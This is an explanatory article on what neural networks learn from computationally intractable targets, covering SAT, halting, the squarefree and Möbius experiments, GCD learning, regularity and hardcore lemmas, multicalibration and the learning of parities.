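# What Neural Networks Learn from Computationally Intractable Targets

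## What is a computationally intractable target, and how can a network be trained on one?

A computationally intractable target is a function that no known algorithm computes in feasible time on all inputs, or that no algorithm computes at all. Typical examples are yes-or-no questions about formal objects, such as whether a logical formula can be made true, whether a statement follows from some premises, or whether a computer program ever stops. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, and training fits those numbers to examples. Researchers can train a network on thousands of instances with their answers and then test it on new ones, where it often scores well above chance. Nobody knows a fast method that gets the answers right in general, so the network must have learned something else. The same puzzle about what a network has learned arises whenever people train an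 AI system on questions they cannot answer themselves.

### Three small instances

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cy share an office, and that three rules hold:

- At least one of Ann, Ben and Cy is in.
- If Ann is in, Cy is in.
- If Ben is in, Cy is in.

Deciding whether any arrangement of people obeys all three rules is an instance of SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. If x, y and z stand for "Ann is in", "Ben is in" and "Cy is in", the formula is (x or y or z) and (not x or z) and (not y or z), where each bracket is called a clause. Having Cy alone in the office satisfies every clause, so such an arrangement exists.

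The same rules give an instance of logical entailment. "Cy is in" follows from them because somebody is in, and if Ann or Ben is in, Cy is too. "Ann is in" does not follow, since Cy may be alone.

One example for the halting problem is a loop that keeps subtracting 2 from a whole number i as long as i is not 0. Starting from 6, the loop passes through 4 and 2, reaches 0 and stops. Starting from 5, it passes through 3, 1 and −1, so it never reaches 0 and runs forever. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) uses a software-verification competition to test language models. The competition counts a program as terminating only if it halts on every possible input, so this loop would count as non-terminating.

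### Certificates and complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Trying every assignment takes exponential time. Three people give eight arrangements, and 300 variables give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

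A satisfying assignment may be slow to find, but it is quick to check. Anyone given the answer "Cy alone" can confirm it by going through the three clauses. Such evidence is called a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every no answer has one.

If a fourth rule requires Cy to be out, no arrangement satisfies all the rules, and no single arrangement can prove this. One proof is to list all eight arrangements and show that each breaks a rule. This formula also has a shorter proof. Cy is out, so Ann and Ben must be out, which leaves nobody in and breaks a rule. But nobody knows a form of proof that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. Whether one exists is the open question of whether NP equals coNP.

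Entailment reverses the asymmetry. The original rules entail "Cy is in" because adding "Cy is out" leaves no possible arrangement, so a yes answer to an entailment question is a no answer to a SAT question. Certificates therefore exist when a statement does not follow from the rules. For example, the arrangement with only Cy in the office proves that "Ann is in" does not follow.

Some problems are less lopsided. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of n sum to zero. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) notes that a checker can verify a proof of either answer in about n^1.5 steps. It also notes that, for SAT, the best known way to verify that a formula is unsatisfiable was no faster than solving it outright.

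A problem is NP-complete if it lies in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every other problem in NP, including scheduling and many kinds of code-breaking. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on all inputs, however long it runs. Halting is undecidable. To see why, suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. Run on its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. Sultan and colleagues mention Rice's theorem, which shows that every non-trivial property of what programs do is also undecidable.

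If a program halts on some input, a record of the run proves it, although the record may be astronomically long. A program that runs forever leaves no such record, though we can sometimes prove that it never halts. For example, the loop above never stops if it starts from 5, because subtracting 2 from an odd number leaves an odd number, and zero is even. But no proof method works for every program that runs forever.

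### Worst case and average case

All of these classes concern the worst case. SAT is called intractable because no known fast algorithm handles every formula, but this doesn't tell us how many formulas are hard. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) distinguishes worst-case from average-case intractability by the inputs that efficient algorithms get wrong. If a problem is intractable in the worst case, every efficient algorithm gets infinitely many inputs wrong, though these can still be a vanishing fraction of the inputs that come up in practice. If it is intractable on average, the inputs that each efficient algorithm gets wrong come up with noticeable probability.

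Average-case difficulty therefore depends on both the problem and the distribution, meaning how likely each input is. Under the complexity theorist Leonid Levin's definition, an algorithm is efficient on average if the probability that it needs more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by some fixed positive power of T, so slower inputs must be rarer. Average running time is a poor measure because an input that takes 2ⁿ steps can be rare enough to barely affect the average, but dominate it when the same algorithm runs on a machine that squares all running times. The median is also a poor measure, because an algorithm could be extremely slow on 30% of inputs and still have a low median.

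Algorithms for intractable problems also differ in how they fail. The SAT solvers used in industry are always correct but sometimes take too long. A neural network that outputs "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" after a fixed amount of arithmetic is always fast but sometimes wrong.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may not be hard on the inputs that a program can generate. Levin showed that there is a distribution on which doing well on average would mean doing well on every input. Nobody has shown this for a distribution that a program can sample from in reasonable time, and training data come from such programs.

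### How much of this hardness is proved

The halting problem has been proved undecidable, but the hardness of SAT is an assumption, because it is still unknown whether P, the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, equals NP. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) reports no solution of P versus NP.

Most theorists expect P and NP to differ, but it is easy to underrate how hard this is to prove. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately silly algorithm for detecting a k-clique, a set of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of the network's matrix and checks whether two of them, at prime-numbered positions, differ by more than 1/k. It does not work, but a proof that P differs from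 NP must rule it out along with every other fast procedure, including those that never search for anything. A commenter on the post objected that the proof that the halting problem is undecidable also rules out infinitely many algorithms, in just a few lines. The usual reply is that the halting proof can ignore running time, and theorists have shown that the same style of argument cannot settle P versus NP by itself. Fortnow's example is also relevant to neural networks, since a trained network is itself a fast procedure that nobody designed and that need not resemble a search.

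Such assumptions can turn out to be false, as two did in October 2026. For decades researchers had built on two hypotheses about problems far easier than SAT: that 3SUM needs essentially n² steps, and that finding the shortest path between every pair of n points (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) needs essentially n³. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. One of the problems involved had been considered among the most reliably hard in its field, and they write that "the evidence seemed good". The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constants that the two researchers call enormous.

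They listed SAT among the problems that their method did not reach. Later that month, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted a hypothesis about SAT too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed for 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three parts, must grow as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. The paper gave an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a proof checked in the Lean proof language. This is still far from polynomial time. For instance, 2 to the power √n also has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, but it eventually overtakes every polynomial. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at the same time. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, by the computer scientist Szeider, showed that this algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and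 clauses, so it only starts to help on larger inputs. SAT remains an intractable target in the sense used here, though that could change because the definition depends on which algorithms are known.

### Training a network on such a target

In supervised training, a procedure called a sampler generates instances with their labels, such as a formula labeled "satisfiable". The label is the answer attached to the instance, and it can differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer. For small formulas, a conventional solver can supply correct labels. Other samplers choose an answer first and build the instance around it, which can change what there is to learn.

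The network outputs a probability for each possible label. A loss function turns that output into a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label in the data. A probability of 0.9 on that label gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives 0.7, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Over many examples, training makes small changes to the network's parameters to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on the probabilities and the labels, so any computation that puts high probability on the right labels will lower it, whether or not that computation involves clauses, proofs or loops.

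Researchers then measure test accuracy, the share of correct answers on instances held back from training. This figure means little without the base rate, which is how often each answer occurs. Of the 2,328 C programs in the competition set that Sultan and colleagues used, 65.6% terminate, so a predictor that always outputs "terminates" scores 65.6%.

A balanced test set removes that shortcut but leaves others. If a sampler produces formulas with varying numbers of clauses, those with more clauses per variable will tend to be unsatisfiable, because each clause rules out some assignments. The clause count is then a statistical feature, meaning an easily computed property that correlates with the label but does not determine it. A rule based on this feature is a heuristic. It takes little compute and is often right on some range of inputs, but it is not guaranteed to work outside that range.

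Test instances usually come from the same sampler as the training instances, so they are in distribution. Formulas that are much larger, or that come from an industrial problem instead of a random generator, are out of distribution. In these formulas, the clause count may correlate with the answer differently, or not at all.

### Why high accuracy needs an explanation

A network has a fixed number of parameters, and the amount of arithmetic in a single pass is either fixed or grows as a modest power of the input's length, so the network is a polynomial-time algorithm. If such a network classified every formula of every size correctly, P would equal NP. The halting problem is harder. A network of any size that produces its answer after finitely many steps is an algorithm, so by Turing's theorem it must be wrong, or give no answer, on some programs.

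This argument concerns inputs of unbounded size. A network may have enough computation for small ones. Ten variables, for example, allow only 1,024 assignments, and a network could in principle check them all. Researchers could also train a larger network for each input size. Even if P differs from NP, this might work with networks of polynomial size, so theorists rely on a somewhat stronger assumption, that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves NP-complete problems. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering does more computation than a single pass allows, but its budget is still finite, and the hardest formulas need more computation than any budget that grows only polynomially provides.

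The argument is also silent on how often the errors occur. A network that scores 95% on a SAT test set has not contradicted anything in complexity theory. Perhaps most of the test formulas were easy, or the sampler left a statistical feature in them, or the network really does carry out a search that works up to a certain size. The score alone cannot separate these cases. (How much of an intractable target any efficient learner could capture is a further question, with theorems of its own.)

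### Computing and predicting

A procedure computes a function if it gives the right value on every input. Predicting the function only requires giving the right value often, on inputs drawn from a particular distribution. A claim about prediction therefore always depends on that distribution, even when the person reporting the accuracy doesn't mention it.

We can use a procedure that always decides satisfiability correctly to find a satisfying assignment. In the office example, we set Ann to "in" and ask the procedure whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. It is, so we keep her in and do the same for Ben and then Cy. After three questions we have a complete arrangement, with everybody in, that a checker can confirm. A formula with 100 variables takes 100 questions.

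A predictor does not offer this. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is about 0.6%. The actual chance may be lower, because the 95% was measured on the sampler's formulas, and a formula with half its variables already fixed no longer resembles those.

Sultan and colleagues found a related gap when they tested language models on program termination. The models often predicted correctly that a program could run forever, but then frequently failed to produce a witness, the field's term for a certificate, that a checking tool would accept.

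## What does a network learn when the answer depends on factoring a number?

A whole number is squarefree if no prime divides it more than once. For example, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree, but 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 is not. The squarefree indicator function is 1 for squarefree numbers and 0 for all others. The Möbius function μ(n) is also 0 if n is not squarefree, but it is 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes and −1 if n is a product of an odd number of them. So μ(12) = 0, μ(15) = 1 and μ(30) = −1.

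The obvious way to compute either function is to factor n. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, notes that no known algorithm is significantly faster, and that nobody knows whether squarefreeness can be tested in polynomial time. One method avoids factoring, but mathematicians expect it to be slower than the best factoring algorithms. Correct labels are still easy to get, because a computer can quickly factor numbers of about a dozen digits. Lowry-Duda trained small networks on such labels, found that they beat the base rate, and then worked out why.

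### The experiment

Lowry-Duda sampled 2 million whole numbers between 2 and 10^13, used 1.8 million for training and held back the rest. The networks' input was each number's remainders after division by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541, rather than its digits. For 25, for instance, the remainders begin 1, 1, 0 and 4, from division by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, these 100 remainders are enough to identify any number up to roughly 10^219, so the input contains all the information needed for a correct answer. However, the remainders don't directly show whether n is divisible by the square of a prime. For example, a remainder of 0 modulo 2 shows that n is even, but no single remainder on the list shows whether n is a multiple of 4. The only apparent way to find out is to reconstruct n from the whole list.

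The networks were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with 4 layers and about 10 million parameters. After 200,000 training examples, accuracy on squarefreeness was 70.64%, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". On the Möbius function it was 50.98%, compared with 39.20% for always answering 0. Much longer training did not improve either figure. The published counts of right and wrong answers cover 20,000 test numbers, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

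### Explanations that failed

One natural guess is that the network reconstructs n, at least roughly. Lowry-Duda tested this by training similar networks on related tasks:

- Given the remainders modulo the first 10 primes, they could not output n.
- Given all 100 remainders, they did no better than chance at deciding whether n was in the lower half of the range.
- Given all 100 remainders, they also did badly at predicting n modulo 4, although a number is a multiple of 4 exactly when that remainder is 0.
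- With 3 removed from the list of primes, they could not work out n modulo 3 from the other remainders.
- Given the remainders modulo the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1223, they did no better than chance on squarefreeness.

The last result was the most informative. Those remainders identify n as well as the original ones, so a network that reconstructed n should have worked with either list. None of this was conclusive, though. Lowry-Duda calls such networks "one-sided oracles" because success shows that the input contains usable information about the answer, while failure may only mean that the network was too small.

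The failure with larger primes raised the question of which primes matter. Lowry-Duda trained a network on only the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3, which have just six possible combinations. It reached 70.1% and did almost as well as the network that had all 100 remainders.

In *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory*, Lowry-Duda (2026) describes a later test on the original kind of network, which shuffled a trained network's input remainders without retraining it. Shuffles that left the remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 in place had practically no effect on accuracy. This complements the two-remainder experiment, which showed only that a network could reach about 70% accuracy from so little information.

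### The parity rule

The explanation is a fact about even numbers. A random whole number is a multiple of 4 with probability 1/4, a multiple of 9 with probability 1/9, and so on for the square of every prime. These events are independent, so the share of numbers that avoid all of them is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)… = 6/π² ≈ 0.608.

Dropping the factor for 4 gives 0.608 / 0.75 ≈ 0.811, the share of numbers not divisible by the square of any odd prime. An odd number cannot be a multiple of 4, so its chance of being squarefree is 0.811. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so an even number's chance of being squarefree is half as large, about 0.405.

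Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right for 81.06% of odd numbers and 59.47% of even numbers, or 70.26% overall. This rule requires only one bit of information about n and no factoring.

The remainder modulo 3 refines these chances, because a third of the multiples of 3 are also multiples of 9.

| Kind of number | Share of all numbers | Chance of being squarefree | Best guess |
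|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 0.912 | squarefree |
| Odd, a multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 0.608 | squarefree |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 0.456 | not squarefree |
| Even, a multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 0.304 | not squarefree |

Both odd rows are above one half and both even rows are below it, so knowing the remainder modulo 3 changes how confident a predictor should be but not what it should guess. The best possible accuracy stays at 70.26%. Using the remainder can still lower a network's training loss, because the loss depends on confidence. With the negative-logarithm penalty, the lowest achievable average loss is 0.670 with no information about n, 0.580 with parity, and 0.543 with parity and the remainder modulo 3.

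Checking divisibility by more primes improves the best guess only for rare numbers. An odd multiple of 15 is squarefree slightly more often than not, with a chance of 0.507. For an odd multiple of 105 = 3 × 5 × 7, the chance falls to 0.443, so the best guess changes to "not squarefree", but only one number in 210 is an odd multiple of 105. An even number's chance of being squarefree never exceeds one half, no matter how many other primes don't divide it. Lowry-Duda calculated that a strategy using divisibility by the first 25 primes reaches 70.34% accuracy. The network's 70.64% is within sampling error of that.

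More generally, if some primes p divide n and some primes q do not, the chance that n is squarefree is 6/π², multiplied by p/(p + 1) for each p and by q²/(q² − 1) for each q. The first version of Lowry-Duda's paper mistakenly prints 1/(p + 1) instead of p/(p + 1). For p = 2, the printed formula gives 0.203 and the corrected one gives 0.405, which agrees with the calculation above. The 0.203 is the share of all numbers that are both even and squarefree, because a third of squarefree numbers are even, as Brown (2021) proves in *The natural density of some sets of square-free numbers*. Dividing this share by 1/2, the share of numbers that are even, gives the chance that an even number is squarefree. The figures for even and odd numbers in Lowry-Duda's paper are correct.

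The corrected formula also explains why the second hundred primes were useless. If 547 divides n, the chance that n is squarefree is multiplied by 547/548. That lowers it from 0.608 to 0.607, a change too small to improve any network's guesses.

The trained network did not follow the parity rule exactly. The rule would be right on 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the rest, while the network was right on 78% and 59%, respectively. Since only two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd, the network must have classified some even numbers as squarefree too. This need not lower accuracy much, because an even number that is not a multiple of 3 is almost as likely to be squarefree as not. Lowry-Duda's explanation therefore accounts for which information the network used and why that information gives about 70% accuracy, but it does not predict every answer.

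### What the input makes easy to see

Networks given n itself, instead of its remainders, learn a different heuristic. They learn to detect divisibility by 4, then by 9, then by 25. Answering "not squarefree" for multiples of 4 and "squarefree" for everything else is correct for about 86% of numbers. Adding the test for 9 raises this to 94%, and the test for 25 raises it to about 97%, because most numbers with a repeated prime factor have a small one. Lowry-Duda reports in the 2026 talk that such networks quickly pass 90% accuracy on squarefreeness and slowly approach 100%.

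This is much better than 70%, but it is not obviously closer to the general method. In *Machine learning and pure mathematics*, Ellenberg asks whether a machine has learned to detect squarefreeness if it learns to reject multiples of p² for more primes p as its data grow. His slides put the accuracy near 100% and the "proportion of concept learned" at 0%. A number is squarefree if no prime's square divides it, so a network that checks a few of these squares has arguably learned a small part of the definition. But a network that checks only a fixed list of small squares would classify 1,009² × 1,013 as squarefree, and its accuracy would be zero on a test set made of such numbers.

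The same dependence on encoding shows up in problems that are easy to compute. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million, written as digits in various bases. In base 10, the transformers were right on 84.7% of random pairs, but they got only 13 of the possible answers from 1 to 100 right, all products of powers of 2 and 5.

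Charton found that three rules described almost all of the predictions:

- Pairs with the same greatest common divisor got the same prediction.
- The divisors predicted correctly were products of primes that divide the base.
- For any other divisor, the prediction was the largest correctly predicted number that divides it.

A number's last digits in base 10 show whether 2 and 5 divide it, and its trailing zeros in base 2 show which powers of 2 divide it. For a pair whose greatest common divisor is 15, the base-10 network therefore output 5, while the base-2 network output 1. Accuracy was still high because 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1, and large common divisors are rare.

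Accuracy depended far more on the number base than on the network. It was about 61% in base 31, which is prime, and 96.8% in base 420, which many small numbers divide. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. With longer training, or with more small numbers and large divisors in the training data, the networks learned more primes one at a time, and the best of these models got 91 of the first 100 divisors right. Charton describes the learned method as a sieve that sorts pairs of numbers by the divisors they share, and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, which is fast and exact.

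Lowry-Duda connects this to the squarefree experiment. A number's remainder modulo a prime is its last digit in that prime base, so listing the remainders is like writing the number in many bases at once. The list shows which of those primes divide the number, but not whether their squares do too.

Encoding can also affect how much of a real algorithm a network learns. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers on a calculation from the Collatz problem. The calculation starts with an odd number n, repeatedly replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd. From 7 the steps are 11, 17, 26 and 13, so the answer is 13. Accuracy was 99.7% when numbers were written in base 24 or 32, but 25% in base 3. The final binary digits of n determine how many steps of each kind to take, and those digits are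 easier to find in even bases.

In every base, the networks learned the same classes of input in the same order, and each class had its own numbers of steps. In over 90% of their errors, they did the arithmetic correctly but took the wrong number of steps. These networks had learned much of the true calculation, so training a small transformer on arithmetic does not inevitably produce the parity rule. That rule was the useful pattern left after the encoding hid the squares.

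### Where the parity rule fails

The rule's 70.26% accuracy depends on half of the test numbers being even. On odd numbers alone, it labels every number "squarefree" and is right 81.06% of the time. That is exactly the share of odd numbers that are squarefree, so the rule no longer distinguishes anything. It scores 0% on even squarefree numbers, such as 6, 10 and 14, because it labels every even number "not squarefree". It also scores 0% on odd numbers with a repeated factor, such as 9, 25 and 45. Lowry-Duda's network sometimes labeled even numbers "squarefree", so it would score above 0% on the even squarefree numbers but would also mislabel some multiples of 4.

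The rule, on the other hand, works just as well on larger numbers, because the link between parity and squarefreeness is the same at 200 digits as at 13. Its accuracy on random numbers would stay at about 70% even where nobody could factor them to check. A one-bit correlation is therefore enough to produce good performance on larger inputs, which is often taken as a sign that a network has learned a general method.

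### The sign of the Möbius function

On the Möbius task, the networks learned only to distinguish 0 from the other two values. Answering 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers is right half the time. Using the remainder modulo 3 as well raises the accuracy to 51.5%, because 0 is the best answer for odd multiples of 3, where the chance of 0 is 0.392 and the chance of each sign is 0.304. The network could therefore reach its 50.98% without any information about the sign. Networks given n itself level off at nearly 70% because they don't learn the sign either. Detecting squarefree numbers perfectly and guessing the sign at random would give 39.2% + 30.4% = 69.6%.

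Lowry-Duda also trained networks on squarefree numbers alone, where the only possible answers are 1 and −1. Accuracy was again about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers, although it was well above the base rate for all numbers, where there are three possible answers.

Lowry-Duda ends the paper with a challenge to train a model that distinguishes 1 from −1 with more than 51% accuracy, using inputs computable in time polynomial in the number of digits. Remainders and digits both qualify, but Pozdnyakov (2026) has since proved in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* that several standard training methods fail to learn the sign from remainders modulo many primes or from digits in a prime base such as 2.

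## How much of an intractable target can any efficient learner capture?

The odd-or-even rule for squarefree numbers is one case of a general pattern. Complexity theorists have proved that for any yes-or-no target, however hard, there is a simple predictor that a class of efficient tests canndistinguish from the target. Those tests also cannot distinguish whatever the predictor misses from coin flips. This limits how much an efficient learner can capture from a given distribution of inputs, though training may stop well short of that limit.

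### The regularity lemma

The main result is the regularity lemma, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved in 2009. It involves four things:

- D is a probability distribution on a finite set of inputs, such as all formulas of a certain length.
- g is the target, which gives each input x a value between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, g(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
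- F is a collection of tests, each of which also gives x a value between 0 and 1. F might contain every function that a circuit with at most s logic gates can compute.
- ε is a small tolerance, such as 0.01.

The lemma says that there is a predictor h, with values between 0 and 1, such that every test f in F satisfies

|E[f(x)·g(x)] − E[f(x)·h(x)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs drawn from D. The predictor is also simple, because a number of tests polynomial in 1/ε is enough to build it. If the tests are circuits of size s, then h is a circuit of size s times a polynomial in 1/ε. Nothing restricts g, which can even be a function that no algorithm computes.

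Suppose g marks squarefree numbers and the tests depend only on whether 2 and 3 divide n. Then h takes the values in the previous section's table, such as 0.912 for odd numbers that are not multiples of 3. For the test "n is even", both averages in the formula are 0.203.

One proof builds h by repeated correction, starting from a constant. Whenever some test f shows a gap larger than ε, the procedure adds ε·f to h or subtracts it, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each correction lowers the mean squared error E[(g(x) − h(x))²] by at least ε². The error starts at no more than 1, so the process stops after at most 1/ε² corrections, or 100 if ε is 0.1.

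A predictor can pass every test without being accurate. If the tests cannot distinguish g from fair coin flips, then h can be 0.5 everywhere. The lemma guarantees that the tests cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low. Trevisan and colleagues also proved that h's average error is at most about twice that of the best simple approximation in F.

They also showed that h sometimes has to be larger than the tests it passes. For every size s, there is a target for which every predictor of size s fails a somewhat larger test. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoided this by letting the size depend on the target. They showed that every target has some size s at which a predictor of size s passes all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰. But with ε = 0.1 and inputs of n bits, their upper bound on s is n to the power 10³⁰⁰, so the result is far from a practical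 way to build such a predictor.

### Multicalibration

Researchers studying the fairness of prediction algorithms wanted a predictor's average to be right for every group in a large collection of overlapping groups, and called this condition multiaccuracy. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that it is exactly the condition in the regularity lemma, with groups in place of tests.

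Multiaccuracy is fairly weak. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two people who each have a 50% chance of some outcome. A predictor that assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other is right on average for the pair, although neither prediction is accurate.

Multicalibration rules this out by also requiring the average to be right among inputs that receive the same prediction v:

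|E[f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε for every f in F and every v.

The vertical bar means that the average includes only inputs with h(x) = v. Efficient constructions make an exception for values of v that rarely occur.

A multicalibrated predictor sorts the inputs into a modest number of pieces, on the order of 1/ε. Within each piece, the labels look like flips of a coin that lands on "yes" with some probability v. An efficient predictor can do little better than give the more common answer on each piece, so its highest achievable accuracy is about the larger of v and 1 − v, averaged over the inputs.

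*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) describes this as an equivalence between hardness and apparent randomness. For short labels, efficient algorithms are right with probability at most about 2^(−k) exactly when the labels are indistinguishable from labels with k bits of real randomness, measured by average min-entropy. A fair coin has k = 1, which gives an accuracy ceiling of 50%. The 70.26% ceiling for predictors that see only whether n is odd or even corresponds to k ≈ 0.51.

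### The hardcore lemma

Suppose that every efficient predictor gets at least a share δ of the inputs wrong. Different predictors might fail on different inputs, so it is not obvious that any particular inputs are the hard ones. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that there is nevertheless a single set on which all of them do badly. In the sharper form that Thomas Holenstein gave in 2005, there is a set H containing at least a share 2δ of all inputs such that, for x drawn at random from H,

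Pr[f(x) = g(x)] ≤ 1/2 + ε for every f in F.

Pr means probability, g is a yes-or-no target, and F contains functions somewhat simpler than the predictors in the assumption. No larger share is possible in general, because being wrong half the time on a share of 2δ already gives an error rate of δ.

Casacuberta and colleagues derive H from multicalibration. In a piece where fewer than half of the labels are "yes", H contains all the "yes" inputs and an equal number of randomly chosen "no" inputs. The tests cannot separate these two equal halves. If the tests depend only on whether n is odd or even, H for squarefreeness contains 81% of even numbers and 38% of odd ones, or 59.5% of all numbers. Half of that, 29.7%, is the error rate of the odd-or-even rule.

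Which inputs are coin-like depends on the tests. Adding a test for divisibility by 4 would settle half of the even numbers. It can also be hard to tell whether a given input is in H. In the example, H contains every squarefree even number, so anyone who could tell that an even number was outside H would know it was not squarefree.

### One model, two accuracies

Suppose that a share q of a test set is coin-like and that the rest is easy. The best efficient predictor gets all of the easy inputs right and half of the others, so its accuracy is

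(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

With q = 0.1, accuracy is 95%. On inputs from another source, where q = 0.9, the same model's accuracy falls to 55%. The formula assumes that only the proportions differ between the two sources, and it can fail otherwise. For instance, the odd-or-even rule would do worse than a coin flip on a test set made up entirely of even squarefree numbers.

The model's confidence can reveal the drop in accuracy if the model can recognize the coin-like inputs. A calibrated model will then assign them a probability of 50%, and its average confidence will fall from 95% on the first source to 55% on the second, matching its accuracy. But if the easy inputs all have the label "yes" and look just like the coin-like ones, the best available prediction is a 95% probability of "yes" for every input. This is well calibrated on the first source, but on the second the model still predicts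 95% when only 55% of the labels are "yes".

For SAT, nobody can calculate q from first principles, because nobody has proved that every efficient predictor must err on at least a certain share of instances. An observed accuracy of 95% doesn't show that q is 0.1 either, since a better efficient predictor might exist.

### Parity and gradient training

A learner may also miss structure that is easy to compute. The standard example is a parity function. The input x is a list of d bits, written as 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in some secret subset S:

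p_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S.

The label is therefore −1 if an odd number of the secret bits are −1. (This has nothing to do with whether a number n is odd or even.)

If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each labeled example becomes a linear equation modulo 2. Slightly more than d examples are then usually enough to solve for S by Gaussian elimination, the method taught at school for simultaneous equations. Parity is therefore a tractable target, yet standard neural networks fail to learn it once S is large.

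The usual explanation uses statistical queries. Gradient training adjusts each parameter using the gradient of the loss, averaged over examples. Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes learners that use only such averages. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of the input and label and receives its average over all examples, up to a small error.

For parities, these averages contain almost no information. Any two different parity functions have zero correlation, because their product is another parity function, which is 1 and −1 equally often. For any function of d input bits with values between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 2^(−d). With 100 bits, a typical correlation is about 2^(−50), or 10^(−15), and detecting it would take around 10³⁰ examples. The gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever subset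 produced the labels. Finding some of the secret bits doesn't help either, since a predictor that has found 49 of 50 is still right only half the time.

Parities of only a few bits are much easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that the number of queries needed to learn a parity of k out of d bits grows as d^k, which is about a million when k is 3 and d is 100.

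The query argument shows that each algorithm fails on some parity, but it does not explain why networks fail on a particular one, such as the product of all d bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent fails on a fixed parity in a simple setting, where the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network needs only |S| + 1 units to compute the parity exactly, where |S| is the number of secret bits. But gradient descent with random starting weights and some random noise needs exponentially many steps in |S| to make any meaningful progress, because the gradients are so small that the weights move almost at random.

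This limit applies to ordinary training, not to every method that uses gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that training on small enough batches can learn parities if the network starts from carefully constructed weights.

Training on intermediate steps also works. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) arranged the calculation as a tree. With eight secret bits, the first level multiplies the bits in four pairs, the second multiplies those four results in two pairs, and the third multiplies the last two results. Each step is therefore a parity of only two values. Training shows all the steps at first, then hides one level of the tree at a time. They proved that a transformer trained this way learns a parity of k bits in log₂ k stages, using a polynomial number of examples, and then gives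 the answer in one pass. The proof covers a simplified transformer with an attention pattern designed for the task. The method also requires someone who already knows the secret bits to write out the steps.

### What Pozdnyakov's theorem covers

The sign of the Möbius function resembles a parity because it depends on whether an integer has an odd or even number of prime factors. Pozdnyakov formalized this resemblance and used it to prove that certain networks cannot learn this sign.

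In the theorem, a network receives either the remainders of n modulo d different primes or the d digits of n in a fixed prime base. Each remainder or digit is encoded as a point on a circle, so a remainder of 2 modulo 5 is two fifths of the way around. The network is fully connected, can have any depth and width, and starts from random Gaussian weights. Training uses gradient descent with added noise and a cap on the size of each gradient. The number of steps, the cap and the inverse of the noise level must each be at most d^C for some fixed C.

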